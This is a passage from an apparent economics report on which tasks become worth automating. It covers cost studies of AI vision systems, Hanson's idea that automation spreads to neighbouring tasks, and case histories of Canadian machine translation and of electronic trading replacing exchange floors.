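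If a single system could serve the whole economy, the share worth automating would be 88%, and most of that increase would come from sharing systems within narrowly defined industries. So in theory, automation is more likely to be worthwhile for a vendor that sells one product to many hospitals than for a hospital that builds its own. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that vendors could reach this scale quickly. Software that finds broken bones on X-rays may not find cancers on ultrasound, firms may refuse to share the data a vendor needs, and signing up thousands of customers is slow and expensive.

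These estimates are now out of date. They used 2023 computing prices and took the engineering costs from one time-series forecasting project that did not involve images. About 40% of the tasks required more than 95% accuracy, a range in which the cost model had no data. Svanberg and colleagues also thought that general-purpose models were unlikely to make fine-tuning unnecessary, partly because they believed progress was slowing, but it has not slowed. Their other reason, that much of the relevant data is private, still partly holds. For example, one manufacturer they studied wanted software to recognise its own spare parts in customers' photographs, and an outside developer would have few pictures of those parts.

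A further limitation, more important for niches, is that the study considered only machines as accurate as the worker on the whole task, on the assumption that a less capable one would do too poor a job to replace anybody. But a less capable machine that abstains from hard cases can replace a worker in the easy ones, as the retina photographs show. The 23% may therefore leave out tasks that a firm could profitably automate in part.

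### Partial automation

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, allows for this by letting firms choose how accurate a system to buy. Each improvement in accuracy saves some labour but costs more than the last. The firm stops when the next improvement would cost more than it saves, and people do the remaining work.

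To measure how quickly costs rise, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a vision model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories. They estimated that, for a task with two possible answers, a small system could do 80% of the visual work, and a system with four times as many training images, five times as much training and a model 20 times as large could do 91%. For a task with 500 possible answers, the same expansion raised the estimated share from 35% to 75%. A firm may therefore reasonably stop at the small system for a simple task, but it has to spend heavily on a complicated one before the system is much use.

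Airport security screeners spend about 24% of their time on eight vision tasks, such as looking for suspicious objects in X-ray images of bags, and each task involves at most 15 categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on two vision tasks with more than 250 categories each. If firms in the same industry shared systems, nearly all of the screeners' time on vision tasks would be worth automating, compared with less than half of the zoologists'. This difference depends on how many people do each task and what they earn, as well as on the tasks' complexity.

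When each firm builds its own system, Li and colleagues find that automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of vision work, measured by pay. Full automation of the visual part of a task accounts for 2.4%, and partial automation for 8.4%. The total rises to 96.7% when firms in the same industry group share systems, and to 99.6% when the whole economy does. The single-firm figure is lower than the earlier paper's 23% because the cost model differs, so the drop does not mean that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. Li and colleagues kept the earlier paper's prices for engineers, data and computing, so their estimates are a poor guide to which tasks are worth automating at current prices.

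They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this for systems that one firm builds for itself. But when one system serves the whole economy, full automation is cheapest for tasks that make up 95.8% of vision pay. In their model, how much work people keep therefore depends heavily on how widely firms can share software. Even then, the affected work accounts for less than 4% of all American pay.

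"Partial automation" covers both autonomous software that clears the normal scans and assistive software that gives a radiologist a shortlist of possible diagnoses for every scan. Only the autonomous kind creates a niche, and Li and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky that favours it. The analysis found that once software decides the cases where its confidence is high, showing people its predictions on the remaining cases helps little, because they give the predictions too little weight and make less effort when the software's confidence seems high.

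### How automation spreads to neighbouring tasks

The discussion so far has assumed that each task has its own fixed cost, but automating one task may make the next cheaper to automate. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed this in *Automation As Colonization Wave*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He compares automation to the settlement of the United States, which spread mainly from places already settled. A farmer had little reason to clear land far from anyone who could buy his crops or sell him supplies.

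In Hanson's account, a task is easier to automate when its inputs are standard, when someone can write down the information that decisions depend on, when the output is easy to judge, and when the surroundings are simple and stable. Automating one task tends to create these conditions for its neighbours. Two tasks are neighbours if the same person tends to do both, if information or objects pass from one to the other, if they happen close together in place and time, or if they benefit from coordination. For example, a hospital that replaces film with digital images puts its scans in a form that software can read. Automation could therefore keep spreading for decades after the underlying technology stopped improving.

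Hanson suggested this to explain a result that had surprised him. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019 to test which job features in the O*NET database predicted automation. The same features predicted it throughout the period, but the typical job changed in ways that made it more suitable for automation, enough to predict a rise in automation of about a third of a standard deviation.

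Pay, employment and two existing measures of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation in automation between jobs. Higher pay and employment predicted more automation, as simple theory and the threshold condition both suggest, since higher pay raises the saving per case and more workers usually mean more cases. But these measures added little once Scholl and Hanson included the best 25 O*NET features, which explained about 55%.

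The strongest predictor of automation was whether equipment speed set the pace of the job. The importance of repeating the same tasks also predicted more automation, while variety predicted less. Hanson takes the first result as support for his account, because a worker whose pace depends on a machine is doing a task next to an automated one. But experts might call such a job highly automated for that very reason. If so, the feature partly describes existing automation and does not explain where automation will go next.

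The ratings also apply to whole jobs, so they cannot show automation moving from one task to another. Average reported automation did not change significantly over the 20 years, but Overcoming Bias' *Automation* quotes the paper's warning that automation may have risen greatly if experts came to expect more before calling a job automated. A note added in May 2025 to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* reports that five more years of data changed the results little. The added data still leave out most of the period in which AI systems have worked as agents.

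Scott Sampson of Brigham Young University also studied O*NET data and found that more automated jobs tended to have smaller later increases in automation. This is only weak evidence against Hanson. If automation spread mainly between tasks in the same job, one might expect more automated jobs to have larger increases. But jobs near the top of the scale have little room to rise, and jobs that experts mistakenly rated too high will tend to be rated lower the next time.

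The best evidence for nearness is still the finding by Demirer and colleagues that AI was more likely to do a step when it also did the steps beside it. They used a language model to put the steps in order. When they tested this method on business processes that practitioners had ordered and on logs of work as it happened, it largely recovered those orders. Their explanation differs from Hanson's, since neighbouring steps in their model share a human check, while in his they share standard inputs and surroundings. Both explanations could be true, and the correlation does not distinguish between them.

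### Candidate determinants

Most published scores of how easily AI could automate an occupation leave out much of this. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the methods behind them and found that most assess only what AI could do in principle, neglecting costs, incentives, the reorganisation of work and decisions by society. Different methods also agreed remarkably little about which occupations were most at risk. A better account would have to consider at least seven possible determinants, each of which makes a prediction that evidence could contradict:

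1. Volume. Machines should start with the most common cases, and software that many organisations can share should arrive before software that each must build for itself.
2. Standard inputs. A machine should work alone sooner where cases look alike and there are few possible answers, as with bags at an airport.
3. Cheap checking or abstention. Either a person can verify the output quickly, or the machine can recognise the cases it is likely to get wrong. Without one of these, even a machine with a good average record should spread slowly.
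4. Low cost per error. Where mistakes are cheap or easy to reverse, the first niche should be wide, and may cover the whole task.
5. Permission and payment. If these are what holds a machine back, its use should jump when a regulator or insurer changes the rules, even if the software has not improved.
6. Nearness to automated steps. Between two tasks of similar difficulty, the one whose inputs already come from a machine should go first.
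7. Scarcity of workers. In the clinic example, raising the labour saved from 10 to 12 euros per scan triples the yearly gain, from 50,000 to 150,000 euros. Machines should therefore appear early where wages are high or where cases would otherwise wait for a person.

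## The history of machine translation since 1949

Translation was one of the first professional tasks that researchers tried to automate. Its history is a useful test of these determinants because one team in Montreal built two systems within a few years of each other. One worked for years, and the other never entered service.

### Early forecasts

In *Translation*, a 1949 memorandum to about 200 acquaintances, Warren Weaver suggested using the new electronic computers to translate. Weaver was a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, and his hopes came partly from wartime code-breaking. A colleague had told him of a man who deciphered a message in Turkish without knowing Turkish, or even that the message was in Turkish. Weaver wondered whether a book in Chinese was simply an English book in a "Chinese code". He also proposed that a computer could work out the meaning of an ambiguous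 word such as "fast" from several words on either side.

In his memorandum, Weaver expected computers to produce useful but inelegant translations of technical writing. He was pessimistic about literature and thought "perfect" translation was almost surely unattainable, so he was not forecasting wholesale replacement.

A bolder forecast followed a demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University in New York on 7 January 1954. In *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, a front-page report in The New York Times, Plumb (1954) described an operator who knew no Russian typing Russian sentences into the computer, which turned them into good English. The system knew 250 words and six rules. For instance, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle", and the program chose between them by checking a code attached to the word's ending. In *The Georgetown-IBM experiment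 demonstrated in January 1954*, Hutchins (2004) notes that the developers had picked the sentences to show what the rules could handle.

Newspapers quoted Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, as saying that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation might be an accomplished fact "in important functional areas of several languages". He did not say in that quote that translators would lose their jobs. The machine also had a crude way of declining to translate: it stopped and rang a bell when the input contained a misprint.

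### Bar-Hillel and ALPAC

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person working more than half-time on machine translation in 1952. He estimated that by the end of 1958, 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time, at a cost of about $3 million a year. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) argued that many research groups were still wrong to pursue fully automatic, high-quality translation, because they could achieve full automation or high quality but not both.

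Bar-Hillel set out his argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), using a short story. Little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that "pen" here means a playpen, because toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. A computer without this knowledge could not work out the meaning by looking at more of the surrounding words. Supplying the knowledge would require a universal encyclopedia and the ability to infer endless facts from it, which Bar-Hillel dismissed as "utterly chimerical". He conceded that such sentences might be rare in scientific articles, but as long as they occurred at all, somebody would have to check every translation.

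He also attacked what earlier writers had called the "80% fallacy", the belief that once a system does 80% of a job, finishing it takes only another quarter of the effort already spent. He thought the rest would take many times the original effort, and that a few per cent would remain out of reach.

Bar-Hillel was wrong that machines could never resolve ambiguities that require general knowledge. Current language models interpret "The box was in the pen" correctly because they learned enough about the world from their training text. His practical advice still held up for more than half a century. He recommended that machines produce drafts for human editors, and warned against programs that always produced smooth text but were right only about 95% of the time, because readers would have few clues to the errors.

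In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the three agencies that paid for most American research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of one doing so. It printed output from four recent systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and the 1954 sentences were easier to read. Its other main finding was that the government had spent about $20 million on the research over ten years, more than it spent on translation itself in a year, to mechanise an industry of fewer than 5,000 people who were already short of work. One government translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

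Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that American funding agencies had been growing pessimistic and cutting their spending for four or five years before the ALPAC report, which is often blamed for ending the funding.

### Weather bulletins

Canada's Official Languages Act of 1969 obliged the federal government to serve the public in both English and French. The output of the government's Translation Bureau rose from 73 million words in 1968–69 to 276 million in 1981–82. From 1973 the Bureau funded TAUM, a machine translation group at the University of Montreal. By then TAUM had a system that could handle most English sentence structures, but it had too many rules to fit in any computer's working memory. The group therefore looked for a small part of the language to start with, an approach Josselson (1971) had already recommended in a review of the field.

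The idea of using machine translation for weather forecasts came from a translator who worked on them. Translators in the weather unit took each English bulletin off a teletype and had 30 minutes to send back a French version. Kittredge writes in *The Development of Automated Translation Systems in Canada* that the repetition bored the translators and led to many errors. Few stayed longer than six months.

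TAUM's system, METEO, began translating weather bulletins from Halifax and Toronto on 25 May 1977, and covered the whole country by June 1978. It relied on the distinctive English of forecasts, such as "Rain today ending late this afternoon". These sentences have no main verb, and nearly all belong to one of five types. The most common type has up to four parts, usually in the same order: an atmospheric condition, a change in it, a place and a time. Only the condition is required. METEO looked up each word in its dictionary, where "snow", for example, was marked as an atmospheric condition, and then compared the words with the permitted patterns. If they matched one, it substituted French words, put them in French order and made the adjectives agree.

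METEO was what this report calls an autonomous system that abstained. If a sentence contained a word missing from the dictionary or matched no pattern, METEO did not try to translate it. It sent the English sentence to a translator's screen and inserted her version in the finished bulletin. Thouin (1982) explains in *The METEO System* that her job was only to translate the rejected sentences, not to correct the others. Translators spot-checked those from time to time.

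METEO rejected about 20% of its input. Most of the rejected sentences were not hard to translate. They usually failed because the forecaster had misspelt a word or ignored the rules for punctuation and layout. Less than 1% of a typical text departed from the usual style, but forecasters tended to abandon that style when the weather was dangerous. Kittredge quotes a warning from Winnipeg that people nearby "should be on the lookout" for severe conditions. The ordinary English verb was enough for METEO to reject the sentence. The system therefore left many of its highest-stakes sentences to people, although it couldn't judge the stakes and nobody had designed it to do this. It would have processed a warning written in the normal style like any other sentence.

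METEO did a large part of one weather unit's translation but very little of the occupation's work, though accounts of its volume differ. According to Thouin, the unit translated 18,000 words a day and gave 11,000 of them to METEO, which finished about 80% of those by itself. METEO therefore completed roughly half the unit's output, or a little over 3 million words a year. Isabelle and Bourbeau's *TAUM-AVIATION* cites a 1984 study that put the yearly volume at 8.5 million words. Kittredge's figure for about 1980 is higher still, at 30,000 words a day. Even at that rate, METEO handled only about 4% as many words as the whole Translation Bureau.

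METEO did not put the weather translators out of work. The Bureau extended its French forecasts to the whole country without adding staff, who had been hard to recruit. By 1982 all but one of the unit's translators had been there for at least two or three years. Thouin reports that they were happy. He worked for the company that maintained METEO, so his account may be too favorable, but the drop in turnover is hard to explain if they disliked the system. He also thought it unwise that translators could not reread and correct the sentences METEO had accepted.

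METEO ran for about 15 minutes a day on the supercomputer that calculated the forecasts, at times when the machine would otherwise have been idle. The computing cost about 3 Canadian cents a word. Environment Canada, the weather service's parent department, used successive versions until 2001, when a competitor won the contract.

### Aircraft manuals

In 1976, before METEO was in service, the Bureau asked TAUM for a system to translate the maintenance manuals of the CP-140, a patrol aircraft that Canada had just ordered. The manuals contained about 90 million words. The Bureau estimated that the four qualified specialists would need ten years to translate them, by which time the aircraft would be obsolete. That estimate looks optimistic, since each specialist would have had to translate about 9,000 words every working day.

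Chandioux (1977), in *Creation of a Second-Generation System for Machine Translation of Technical Manuals*, reported that the system, TAUM-AVIATION, was due to go into operation in November 1978. Unlike METEO, it was to have human revisers from the start. Chandioux wrote that older translation programs were not reliable enough for texts on which lives depended.

The language of the manuals was much harder. The instruction "Remove fitting and drain plug" could mean removing two parts, or removing one and draining the other. To choose correctly, the program needed the information that mechanics drain tanks but not plugs. Similarly, "replace" is *remplacer* in French if the mechanic fits a new filter, but *remettre en place* if she puts the same part back. Long strings of nouns, such as "wing fold logic tree diagram", raised the same difficulty. TAUM responded by writing a small part of Bar-Hillel's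 encyclopedia by hand. Its dictionary classified words by about 35 features of meaning, and by March 1981 it had 4,054 English entries.

An independent consultant evaluated the system in March 1980 on 14,000 words about hydraulics, taken from the manuals of two aircraft and a tank recovery vehicle. Revisers gave its translations about 80% of the rating they gave to unrevised human ones. But it produced nothing at all for about a third of the sentences, titles and table entries, and a reviser had to translate those from scratch. Isabelle and Bourbeau break down the cost as follows, in Canadian cents per word:

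| Stage | Machine translation, revised | Human translation, revised |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the text | 1.4 | – |
| Translating | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| Revising | 6.8 | 3.0 |
| Transcribing and proofreading | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 18.3 | 14.5 |

Machine translation took less than half as much working time as human translation but still cost more, partly because computing was expensive and partly because revisers earned more than translators. If the price of computing had halved, machine translation would have cost slightly less.

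The fixed costs were a bigger obstacle. Macklovitch (1984), in *Recent Canadian Experience in Machine Translation*, reports the consultant's estimate that one person could add at most 450 terms a year to the dictionary, at about $49 each. At that rate, another 10,000 terms would have taken one person 22 years and cost $490,000. The system also needed five to six million words a year to pay for its eight-person operating team, more than the Bureau regularly had in hydraulics and related fields.

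To see whether the system could be extended to other parts of the aircraft, TAUM tried it on 5,800 words from the electronics manuals. The grammar worked even better than it had on hydraulics, but the classifications of meaning did more harm than good. Each new subject would have needed extensive new dictionary work.

The Bureau had spent over $2.7 million on machine translation between 1976 and 1980. It gave up on using the system for the CP-140 in September 1981, and TAUM, which had no other funding, disbanded. Macklovitch, who had worked at TAUM before joining the Bureau, defended the decision but thought the project was a scientific success. He also mentioned that TAUM had lost its director early on and had to coordinate teams in two cities, problems that were unrelated to language.

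### Wider uses for imperfect output

METEO's niche was hard to copy because few texts are as regular as weather bulletins. Some companies made their technical manuals more regular by adopting a controlled language, which limits the words and sentence patterns writers may use so that software can translate the text more reliably. Xerox did this from 1978, and the machinery maker Caterpillar later built a translation system around its own restricted English. The method depends on writers obeying the rules. Canada had rules for weather bulletins before METEO, but forecasters often broke them, and Thouin thought that imposing stricter rules to suit the software would have been a mistake.

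Another use was rough translation for people who could tolerate errors. ALPAC cites a 1965 test in which people read unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers 21% more slowly than human translations, with 29% lower comprehension. But many readers would otherwise have had no translation at all. Euratom, the European nuclear agency, gave scientists at its centre in Ispra, Italy, unedited machine translations from the 1960s onwards. This niche was older than METEO's and was defined by the type of reader rather than the type of text. Its readers were specialists who could often tell when a sentence was nonsense, and could ask for a proper translation if the paper looked important.

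Free web services later opened that niche to everyone. AltaVista launched Babel Fish in 1997, and Google launched Google Translate in 2006. By 2016 Google was translating more than 100 billion words a day. If a professional translates 2,500 words a day, matching that volume would take 40 million translators, far more than the profession has ever had. Most of this text must therefore have been material nobody would have paid a person to translate.

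### Post-editing

In post-editing, a person corrects the machine's draft before anyone uses it. This makes machine translation an assistive system, but for decades post-editing saved little. In a small experiment by ALPAC, it took as long as translating from scratch, although the translators said they would do it for less per word. In 1981 the Canadian Bureau published a trial of three commercial systems on 6,300 words. With revision, they cost between 8.9 and 14.3 cents a word, compared with 14.5 cents for human work in the earlier test. But the revisers found the output so laborious to correct that they often ignored it and translated the original. The study did not recommend buying any of the three systems.

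Post-editing became much more attractive after 2016, when services began to switch to neural machine translation. Neural systems learn from large collections of translated text, so they don't need handwritten dictionary entries at $49 each. Chatbots built on large language models, which followed in 2022, can also take instructions about style or terminology and use context from across a long document, whereas TAUM's system translated each sentence separately.

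For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) surveyed members of Quebec's professional association for translators in November and December 2025. More respondents agreed than disagreed that their work was moving from translating to post-editing. Many also reported losing work and having clients who insisted they use AI tools. Only about 18% of members started the survey and far fewer finished it, so the results cannot give precise rates for the profession.

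*Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* (Mao and Zheng, 2026) shows the same shift. It cites earlier surveys in which 13.5% to 37% of professional translators used generative AI. In its own survey, from spring 2025, 274 of 358 respondents (77%) used it. People who answer a questionnaire about AI are probably keener on it than most, but use had probably risen as well.

Mao and Zheng also review studies in which language models matched human translators on non-literary texts but did worse on literature, cultural references, specialised terms and languages with little training data. Those studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so some of these weaknesses may have shrunk since. Mao and Zheng add that fluent mistakes make post-editing harder, as Bar-Hillel feared smooth but unreliable output would. METEO's limited grammar forced it to leave some sentences untranslated,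 whereas a language model will translate almost anything. Translation companies therefore often use separate software to estimate the quality of each translated sentence and send the doubtful ones to a person.

### Translations that still need a person

By 2026 people routinely read machine translations that no translator had checked. Microsoft has published support articles this way since the early 2000s, and online shops do the same with product listings and customer reviews. Social networks and web browsers translate on request. Mistakes in these texts usually do little harm, and readers often know that the text was machine-translated.

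The law requires a human translator mainly where a mistake could harm someone's health or rights. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule requiring a qualified human translator to review machine translations in health care when accuracy is essential, when the text is critical to a patient's rights or benefits, or when the original is complex or technical. American immigration authorities require a translator to certify that each translated document is complete and accurate. This requirement does not forbid the use of software, but it makes a named person responsible for the result.

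The rules for European patents are stricter. Since June 2023, a company that wants a single patent covering many EU countries has also had to file a translation, which under the regulation should not be automated. This requirement will lapse after six to twelve years, once machine translation of patents is good enough. One purpose of the human translations is to help train the software.

Other requirements come from contracts. Many clients ask agencies to follow ISO 17100, an international standard that requires one person to translate and another to revise, and excludes post-edited machine output. In publishing, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, offers its members a contract clause that stops a publisher from using AI translation without the author's consent. Self-published authors can choose differently, and in November 2025 Amazon introduced a service that translates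 their e-books with AI and lets them sell the result without checking it first. Literary translation thus keeps its human translators by agreement, even though literary texts are among the hardest for machines to translate.

### What the two Canadian systems can show

METEO and TAUM-AVIATION were built by the same group for the same customer and translated between the same languages. Both also left some of their input untranslated, about a fifth for METEO and about a third for TAUM-AVIATION. This worked only for METEO, because the translations it did produce were good enough to send out unread, whereas a reviser still had to read everything that TAUM-AVIATION produced.

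A shortage of translators was not enough either. They were scarce for both kinds of text, and probably scarcer for aircraft manuals. But the shortage helps explain why Canada paid for machine translation in the 1970s, when the United States, which had thousands of underused translators, had largely stopped funding it.

The contrast fits the predictions about volume and standard inputs well, but it does not distinguish between them. Weather bulletins were more regular than the manuals, arrived in a steadier stream and were out of date within hours, and their translation ran on a computer that somebody else had paid for. With only two systems to compare, any of these differences could have been decisive. The evidence for nearness is mixed because TAUM's grammar carried over from hydraulics to electronics but its dictionary did not.

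The history is also a poor guide to how fast a niche widens. Almost 40 years passed between METEO's first bulletin and the switch to neural systems, long enough for most of a translator's career. But general translation systems came from a different method that did not build on METEO's dictionary, rather than from METEO's gradual expansion. Once they were good enough, web companies released them for nearly every kind of text at once. This counts partly against the claim about narrow niches, because machine translation was quickly accepted across a broad range of subjects, although mostly for low-stakes reading that translators had never been paid to translate.

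## The history of automated trading since the 1960s

Unlike most machine translation, automated trading took over work that firms paid people very well to do. Computers began with orders too small for most professionals to bother with, and over about four decades they nearly eliminated one occupation, trading shares and futures face to face on an exchange floor.

### Jobs on the trading floor

For most of the twentieth century, an order to buy shares on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) passed through at least two people. A floor broker collected it from a booth at the edge of the trading floor and carried it to the post where that company's shares traded. There he met the specialist the exchange had assigned to the stock. Keith and Grody write in *Electronic Automation at the New York Stock Exchange* that the specialist ran the auction, held orders until the price was right, helped brokers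 find someone to trade with, and bought or sold with his own money when nobody else would. In the late 1980s, specialists used their own money for less than 20% of the shares traded.

A market maker stands ready both to buy and to sell, and earns the spread, the gap between his buying price and his slightly higher selling price. The NYSE had one market maker for each stock. On Nasdaq, an American stock market that opened in 1971 without a floor, several dealers competed in each stock. Their prices appeared on screens, but they dealt by telephone, as bond dealers did. Traders of futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date, stood in pits and shouted, a method known as open outcry.

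Floor traders also exchanged information. For *Blended Automation*, Beunza and Millo (2015) studied the NYSE floor over about ten years. In 2003 they saw a broker describe a large buy order to a specialist before handing it over. The specialist thought it was "a little heavy", meaning that many others were trying to buy, so the broker could come back at a better time. If the broker had announced the order to everyone, sellers would have raised their prices.

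In 1971, the economist Fischer Black proposed doing without most of the people who handled stock trades, in a two-part article called *Toward a Fully Automated Stock Exchange*. He argued that, with a few changes, a network of computers could do the work of brokers, dealers and exchanges much more cheaply, without making prices less stable or treating small investors unfairly. Beunza and Millo explain that Black saw no need for specialists to smooth out prices, because prices in an efficient market should move at random anyway.

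This was more a proposal than a forecast. Black came closer to forecasting in *Equilibrium Exchanges* (1995), where he argued that dealers in a frictionless market would lose money, and so "exchanges will have no specialists market makers". Foucault, in *Algorithmic Trading*, writes that trading on the NYSE had changed little between 1792 and 1971, and that 40 years after Black asked whether a computer could replace the specialist's judgement, market forces had shown that it could.

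### Small orders first

In the late 1960s, trading grew faster than brokers could process the paperwork. The NYSE closed on Wednesdays to catch up, and more than 100 brokerage firms failed, according to Flanagan (2016) in *Equities*. The industry badly needed computers, but the first ones to execute trades handled only odd lots, orders for fewer than the standard 100 shares.

Bill Lupien, an official at the Pacific Coast Stock Exchange, worried that its trading floor could not keep up. The exchange built a system called SCOREX for odd lots, and Lupien used it to trade shares of Occidental Petroleum. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* describes this as the first electronic trade in history and dates SCOREX to 1968. Grody and Levecq (1993), in *Past, Present and Future*, say that the system started in 1969 under another name.

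Odd lots were easy to automate because nobody had to negotiate a price. In New York, special dealers filled them at the price of the next full-sized trade, plus or minus an eighth of a dollar. By the late 1970s all the regional exchanges traded electronically. Their computers could work without a specialist's judgement because they matched prices established on the NYSE, where specialists still exercised it.

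The NYSE began automating its own odd lots in 1966, partly to replace a network of pneumatic tubes and free some floor space. Keith and Grody think the project's most valuable result was a standard format for electronic orders, which full-sized orders could use later. Hanson describes this kind of spread to neighbouring tasks. Members accepted the project because most of them made their money from other business.

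They rejected nearly everything more ambitious. In the early 1970s the exchange planned a system called CENTAUR, in which floor brokers would have worn batteries on their belts and plugged portable terminals into the trading posts. Around that time, the head broker of one large firm found that someone had altered his order forms to make them easier to type into a computer. He tore them up in the middle of the floor and refused to trade until he got the old ones back. The exchange couldn't simply overrule such people, because they owned it. Keith and Grody add that CENTAUR and similar systems would have brought no benefit until nearly everyone used them, so there was no way to start small.

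The system that succeeded, Designated Order Turnaround (DOT), took about an afternoon to design. From 1976 it sent small orders electronically to the specialist's post, where they came out on cards that looked much like the existing order tickets. To report a trade, the specialist marked the card, and a computer filled in the details. DOT was useful even if only some specialists took part, and it left specialists in charge of every trade. In 1984 an improved version began to accept orders of up to 2,000 shares. Larry Harris, later the chief economist of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the SEC Historical Society that specialists "still had to basically press the button".

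The NYSE's Automated Bond System had a similar limit. *The long, promising evolution of screen-based trading* (Focus, 2011) calls it the first fully electronic financial market and dates it to 1977. Grody and Levecq date it to 1974, but the NYSE's chairman wrote about its launch in November 1977, which favours the later date. Before the system, finding a match for a corporate bond could take an hour of searching through filing cabinets. The system listed bids and offers and suggested matches, but a match became binding only after the brokers involved approved a printed copy, so in that respect it was assistive rather than autonomous.

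Other exchanges also divided the work in ways that protected their members:

| Year | Exchange | What the computer handled | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 or 1969 | Pacific Coast | Odd lots | Set the prices, in New York |
| 1976 | New York | Delivery of small orders | Executed every order |
| 1977 | New York | Lists of corporate bond orders | Approved every match |
| 1977 | Toronto | Trades in inactive stocks | Traded active stocks on the floor |
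| 1982 | Tokyo | The file of waiting orders | Matched the orders by hand |
| 1984 | Nasdaq | Orders below 1,000 shares in 25 stocks | Set prices and traded larger amounts by telephone |

Toronto began automating with inactive stocks, although one might expect machines to start where volume was highest. Its floor traders made more money from active stocks, so they did not mind losing the others. Futures exchanges instead limited electronic trading by time of day. In 1987 the leaders of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange persuaded its members to approve an electronic system, Globex, by promising that it would never open during normal trading hours unless the members voted for it. They also promised the members 70% of Globex's profits. The system began trading in 1992.

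Futures already looked like good candidates for automation by 1982. In *Electronic Trading in Futures Markets*, Burns (1982) pointed out that every exchange still traded them by hand, although the contracts were standardised and the volume was high. The people whom the machines would replace owned the exchanges, whereas radiologists do not usually own the hospital that buys software to read scans. For about 20 years, the exchanges' owners kept automation away from their most profitable trades, even those well suited to it.

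The Cincinnati Stock Exchange had less to protect, since its revenue and membership values were falling when Donald Weeden and his brother Frank, who ran a trading firm, offered it an electronic matching system. It began experimenting with the system in 1976 and closed its floor in 1980, nine years before any other stock exchange became fully electronic. Its share of trading approached 5%, and exchanges in New York strongly resisted it.

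### How futures pits lost their customers

Existing exchanges would not convert, so electronic futures trading came mainly from new ones. Eight of the first ten fully electronic futures and options exchanges were new organisations with no trading floor to protect. The first, Intex, opened in Bermuda in October 1984 and failed. Its founders made some mistakes, but the Chicago exchanges also hinted to brokers that firms trading on Intex might lose their best booths. The second, which opened in New Zealand in January 1985, was electronic because seven wool traders in four towns could not agree on which town should have the trading floor.

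The decisive contest was over futures on German government bonds. The London International Financial Futures Exchange (LIFFE), a floor-based exchange, started trading them in 1988 and soon had one of the world's busiest futures markets. The Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), a new electronic exchange backed by German banks, offered the same contract from 1990. It was cheaper and let customers see more of the prices, yet LIFFE kept about two-thirds of the business for years. In 1996 the American regulator let the DTB place terminals in the United States, and over the next two years the DTB cut its fees. Its volume in the contract rose nearly fivefold between 1996 and 1998, while LIFFE's fell almost to zero.

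The long delay and the sudden collapse both happened because traders want to be where other traders are, since they can deal quickly there at a good price. A better system may therefore attract few customers until enough traders move, after which the rest have a strong reason to follow. Reading scans is different because software that reads one hospital's mammograms does not become better or worse for a patient when another hospital switches.

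At about the same time, the exchanges' owners stopped protecting the trading floors. The Cato Institute's *Electronic Exchanges Are Inevitable and Beneficial*, an article from the late 1990s, observed that almost every major exchange was considering becoming a for-profit company and that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange had already voted to do so. Outside shareholders had no reason to preserve floor jobs for their own sake. The article also correctly predicted that electronic trading would dominate.

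The pits were nearly empty by the time they closed. IntercontinentalExchange shut its New York floors in October 2012, as Fortune (2016) reported. In February 2015, CME Group (2015), which now owns the main Chicago exchanges, said that open outcry had fallen to 1% of its futures volume and that it would close most of its futures pits that summer. CME Group (2016) then announced the end of its New York floor, where the remaining options trading made up 0.3% of its energy and metals volume. The pandemic closed its other pits in March 2020, and CME Group (2021) decided not to reopen them, except for one that traded options on interest rates. The closures of 2015 came thirty years after the New Zealand exchange, but pit traders would have needed to look for other work well before the closures were announced.

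### Shares and the end of the specialist

In New York, specialists kept their position into the 2000s. Small orders went straight to the specialist's electronic order book, floor brokers worked the larger ones, and dealers in offices upstairs arranged the largest, according to Mondo Visione's *End of the Road or New Beginning for NYSE Specialists*.

Two kinds of software broke down this division. The first matched buyers with sellers. Island, a private trading system founded in 1996, always filled the best-priced order first and, among equal prices, the earliest. No market maker set the price or chose whom to serve. The second kind split up large orders. A fund that wanted to buy a million shares could have a program buy them in small pieces over the day, so that other traders would not notice and raise their prices. Machines could then handle large orders without the discreet negotiation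 brokers had used, because the software had split one difficult trade into many easy ones. For investors who still wanted to trade large amounts at once, banks built dark pools, electronic markets that kept orders secret until they had matched.

The SEC then made it much harder for the NYSE to stay slow. Its Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005, directed orders to whichever exchange showed the best price, and from 2007 required the NYSE to respond to each order within a second. An auction on the floor could take 30 seconds. The exchange introduced a system called Hybrid, in which specialists worked alongside matching software, but the software had often filled an order before a specialist could react. The NYSE's share of trading in the stocks it listed fell from 71% in 2006 to 27% in 2009.

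Beunza and Millo report both that share and the share of the NYSE's own volume that went through specialists and floor brokers. Multiplying the two gives the floor's share of all trading in these stocks:

| Year | NYSE's share of trading in its listed stocks | Floor's share of NYSE volume | Floor's share of all trading in these stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 80% | 48% | 38% |
| 2003 | 78% | 37% | 29% |
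| 2005 | 76% | 29% | 22% |
| 2006 | 71% | 19% | 13% |
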